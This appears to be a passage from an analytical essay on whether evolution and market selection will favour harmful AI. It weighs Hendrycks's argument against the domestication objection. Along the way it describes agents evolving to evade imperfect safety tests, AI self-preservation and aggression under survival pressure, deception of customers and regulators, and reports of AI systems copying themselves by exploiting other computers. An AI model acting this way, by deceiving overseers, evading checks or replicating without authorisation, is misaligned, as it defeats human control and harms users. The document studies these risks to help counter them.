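When removal is random, the difference between the two rows measures how agents react to the threat. When agents read nothing about removal, the difference between the two columns measures the effect of selection. Drift affects all four conditions, so each needs several runs. The two effects may not be additive, because a threat could change which behaviour earns a high score.

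Hiding the threat takes more than deleting one sentence, because the name "survival arena" or an energy bar near zero may be enough for a model to recognise a survival story. The researcher could call energy "credits" and death "leaving the session" while keeping every payoff the same. If aggression disappears, the agents were reacting to the wording, but if it remains, they may have worked out that attacking benefits them. The language model that rewrites prompts could also introduce a threat, so somebody should read the prompts it produces.

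Another control varies whether agents need the resource. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), each of four agents needs 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. In the scarce condition, each starts with 10 and they share a battery that holds another 10, so all four survive only if each draws exactly 2.5. In another condition, each starts with 15 and needs nothing from the battery. An agent that takes too much in both conditions isn't doing so to survive.

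Timing also helps distinguish a reaction to the prompt, which should appear in the first generation, from evolved behaviour, which needs time to spread. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under survival pressure to a self-preservation trait measured inside the model. If founding agents already show the same trait and behaviour, selection in the simulation can't have created them.

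The most direct test is to run prompts from the founders and the last generation on the same model in the same new environment, with no mention of removal. Any difference in behavior must come from the inherited text. Comparing that difference with the change in the random-removal runs would show how much selection contributed. If the founders' prompts led to attacks in 20% of trials and the last generation's in 50%, the researcher would need about 36 independent trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Prompts from one run often share an ancestor, so repeated trials within a run can't replace separate runs.

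Selection can also act on role-play. If some prompts make a model react more strongly to danger, and agents with those prompts leave more copies, evolution will spread a habit the model learned in training. Removing the threat might stop the behaviour at first, but if the scoring rule still rewards aggression, selection could favour other prompts that produce it.

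## The argument that selection will favour selfish AI systems

Nobody designed the token market's agents to be silent and inaccurate; such agents spread because of a payment rule. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will shape AI development as a whole in a similar way, and that the systems that spread most will tend to act against human interests. Its critics mostly accept that AI systems can evolve, but dispute whether evolution will be dangerous while people decide which systems to copy.

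### Hendrycks's argument

The argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems will vary. Hendrycks expects many agents rather than one, because armies, companies and individuals want different things.
2. Their traits will persist from one version to the next. Developers modify earlier versions, and even a model they train from scratch reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before.
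3. Some systems will spread more than others, because customers keep what works and competitors imitate it.
4. The pressure will be strong. Companies and states that hold back will lose to those that don't, and a generation of AI systems could last minutes rather than decades.
5. What spreads will be selfish.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, and AI systems meet them easily. But they can also hold when selection is weak or harmless, so the conclusion depends on the last two.

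Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so would benefit it and go unnoticed. He also expects selection to favour agents that merely seem useful, and agents that are hard to switch off because a business depends on them.

Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature could protect people. Reciprocity would protect people only while they have something to offer in return. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they carry the same genes, would make AI systems favour one another. (Selection favours helping a relative when the ratio of cost to benefit is below the degree of relatedness. Hendrycks reverses this condition, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.) Group selection would favour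 groups without people once people contribute nothing. More intelligent systems might also become more moral, but this protects people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them.

### Selfishness without intention

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes infected ants climb blades of grass, where cattle eat them and become its next hosts. The fluke does this without malice or a plan. Similarly, an AI system that takes over people's jobs counts as selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a human being.

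*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits more narrowly, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. This definition is more useful. If any trait that helps a system spread is selfish, the fifth premise is true almost by definition, and even a translation program's accuracy counts as selfish if it helps the program spread. The argument requires the stronger claim that the traits that spread will harm people.

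Harm doesn't require anything like a selfish character, either. Ramsey and Tao, whom Pilgrim and colleagues list among those who warn of uncontrolled AI evolution, state this position in the title of a 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The agents in the token market, for example, didn't seek power or try to survive, but their spread harmed anyone who wanted a correct answer.

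### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) centres on control of reproduction. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI agents in particular could soon meet all the conditions for evolution.

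The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels consider this a possible "major transition", one of the rare events that change how evolution itself works. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), there have been only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that the three also think evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. This is plausible, since viruses do great damage without any intelligence.

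The three researchers' main worry about control comes from an analogy with antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* summarises the parallel claim that any imperfect control of AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape it. Evolving AI might not have to wait for a chance mutation. The technology site Stuff explains that a language model could predict what it needs in order to replicate, then find suitable code and add it to itself, much as bacteria acquire genes from one another. The researchers accept that a catastrophe would be less likely if humans controlled AI reproduction as breeders do with animals.

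### The domestication objection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, they inherit traits, and some leave more puppies than others. But breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so in many breeds selection favoured meekness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in this broad sense but draws a conclusion that follows only if selection is blind.

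Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are still domesticated. GPT-5 exists because its developers decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development is far from a typical case of Darwinian evolution, since designers can foresee some effects of a change, make large leaps and borrow from several lineages at once.

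Boudry applied the objection to evolvable AI in a 2026 letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. He says in *What Does AI Want?* that AI wants "nothing much".

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. Developers under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he sees their choices as one way natural selection operates. As evidence, he cites the move from chess programs with inspectable rules to neural networks that nobody fully understands. Developers gave up transparency because neural networks performed better. This shows that competition can remove a useful safety property, but not that it produces selfish systems.

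Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made aviation safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators punish them and courts make them pay. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. This example shows that competition doesn't always erode safety. But a plane crash is easy to notice, and it harms the airline's own customers. If an AI agent quietly deceives a regulator or a rival's customers, the company using the agent may benefit and so have little reason to replace it.

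Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Their objection therefore counts strongly against the claim that selection will produce power-hungry systems by default, but much less against the claim that it will produce harmful ones.

### When breeders can see only behaviour

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour. Testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An agent that fails badly once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and a breeder would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. In a million real uses, the agent would fail about 100 times.

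Boudry and Friederich answer a related worry, that developers don't understand how their systems work inside, by noting that breeders succeeded for centuries without knowing about genes. They also mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. But software can reach millions of users before anyone discovers a rare fault, whereas a bad crop does limited damage and the breeder can return to an earlier variety.

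Breeding with an imperfect test can also select for behaviour that evades the test. Suppose a harmful shortcut gives agents 5% more copies per generation, and the breeder removes every agent caught using it. If the test catches half of the agents that use the shortcut, the shortcut soon disappears, because its users leave only 1.05 × 0.5, or about 0.53, times as many copies as honest agents. But if the test catches only 1% of the agents that use a variant of the shortcut, those agents leave 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, times as many copies as honest agents, so the variant spreads. If it starts in one agent in 10,000, it reaches half of a large population after about 240 generations.

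How long this takes depends on what evolves. If each generation is a yearly release of a new model, 240 generations take 240 years, and developers would have plenty of time to improve the test. If agents rewrite their prompts every day, they take about eight months. So Hendrycks's claim about rapid generations is much more plausible for prompts and other text around a model than for the models themselves.

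Boudry and Friederich also object to scenarios in which an AI system deceives its breeders. They argue that a system must already be selfish to want to deceive them, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. This is a good objection if deception has to be deliberate. But selection can also favour agents whose faults happen to be ones the test doesn't detect, just as careless laboratories spread in Smaldino and McElreath's model although none of them cheated. Undetected harm accumulates this way, but a desire for power would need a separate explanation.

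### Whether noise weakens the argument

A noisy score weakens selection for harmful traits as well as useful ones, but usually not enough to defeat the argument. For a given share of survivors, the gain per generation is proportional to the square root of the score's reliability. If random error is ten times as large as the true differences between agents, a large population still evolves about a tenth as fast as it would with perfect scores.

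The drift barrier gives small populations more protection against selection for harmful behaviour. If a harmful shortcut has a fitness advantage of only a few per cent, a society of 20 agents will evolve it only slightly more often than by chance, while a market with thousands of agents has no such protection.

Unequal noise in measurements may also help harmful agents. A company can measure an agent's profits very precisely over millions of transactions, but it has much less evidence about rare harm. Selection for profit then works at nearly full strength, while selection against harm depends on a few noisy tests. Averaging more sales data would make this imbalance worse.

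### Harm from copying bias and drift

A population can also become more harmful without any selection. If a copying bias raises the chance that agents exaggerate their success by half a percentage point with each rewriting, that chance will be ten percentage points higher in every lineage after 20 rewritings. Reducing competition would not prevent this. The bias could equally be beneficial, as it may have been in the arithmetic market's neutral condition.

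Drift has no preferred direction, so it can't steadily make agents more selfish, but it can spread a single fault widely. Suppose four equally useful models share a market, one has a hidden flaw, and customers happen to converge on one model. There is a one-in-four chance that every customer ends up with the flaw. The average risk is unchanged, but the failures would happen everywhere at once.

Hendrycks's conclusion is therefore too narrow in one respect. Even if Boudry and Friederich are right that people will keep control of reproduction, biased rewriting and chance can still spread harmful traits that nobody chose.

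### Who controls copying

Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, so their most urgent disagreement is about how close it is. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this isn't yet a consequence of evolution. Copying alone is not enough for evolution, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves but have no source of variation.

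A useful measurement would be how many further copies each unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. Suppose defenders delete 90% of copies before they can reproduce, and each of the rest makes eight more. Each copy then makes 0.8 more on average, and an outbreak that starts with one copy reaches a total of about five before it dies out. A variant that lowers the deletion rate to 85% would make 1.2 more per copy, so its numbers could grow. If such differences are inherited and determine which copies survive, people no longer fully control selection.

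This number could serve as one of the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh (2026) ask for in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful, but that regulators can't act on it until they can tell when a system has become too evolvable. They propose supplementing existing checks with an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

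Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems that escaped human control might plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. But this is little reassurance for people, because domestication made dogs gentle only as a result of breeders selecting for that trait, and an AI system that chose its own successors might select for other traits.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The Rio Declaration, which they quote, makes the weaker claim that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This weaker principle seems enough to justify limits on self-copying, which few legitimate products need, but more expensive restrictions would require better evidence about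 the size of the risk.

### Selection against deliberate design

Researchers could use the Price equation to measure whether developers can counteract market selection. Suppose the average AI agent in use deceives customers in 10% of conversations. Over a year, customers move towards more deceptive agents, and the average rises to 12%. Developers then release a new version of each agent with a deception rate three percentage points lower, which brings the average down to 9%. Selection added two points and design removed three, so developers more than offset the effect of selection. If design had removed only one point, the average would have risen to 11% overall, which would favour Hendrycks's argument.

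The measurement would need tests that developers hadn't used to choose the new versions. It would also need selection gradients to separate deceptiveness from ability, because customers who prefer a deceptive agent may be choosing it for its other qualities.

### Whether traits survive a new model

Selection can build up a trait over many generations only if each new model retains enough of it. Hendrycks is right that developers reuse designs and data, but this doesn't show that new models also retain a tendency to deceive. If they retained only part of the increase, it would level off, just as knowledge does when each generation retains only part of what the last one knew. For example, if selection adds one point of deceptiveness during each model's time on the market, and the next model retains only 20% of the accumulated increase, the total increase never exceeds 1.25 points.

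Researchers could estimate the retained share by running the same tests on successive models from many developers and checking whether unusually deceptive models tend to have unusually deceptive successors. They would have to test prompts separately, because companies often keep their instructions and notes when they replace a model. Traits that evolved in this text could survive even if the new model inherited nothing from the old one. Comparing how the new model behaves with the old text and with a fresh prompt for the same job would show how much of the behaviour carried over.
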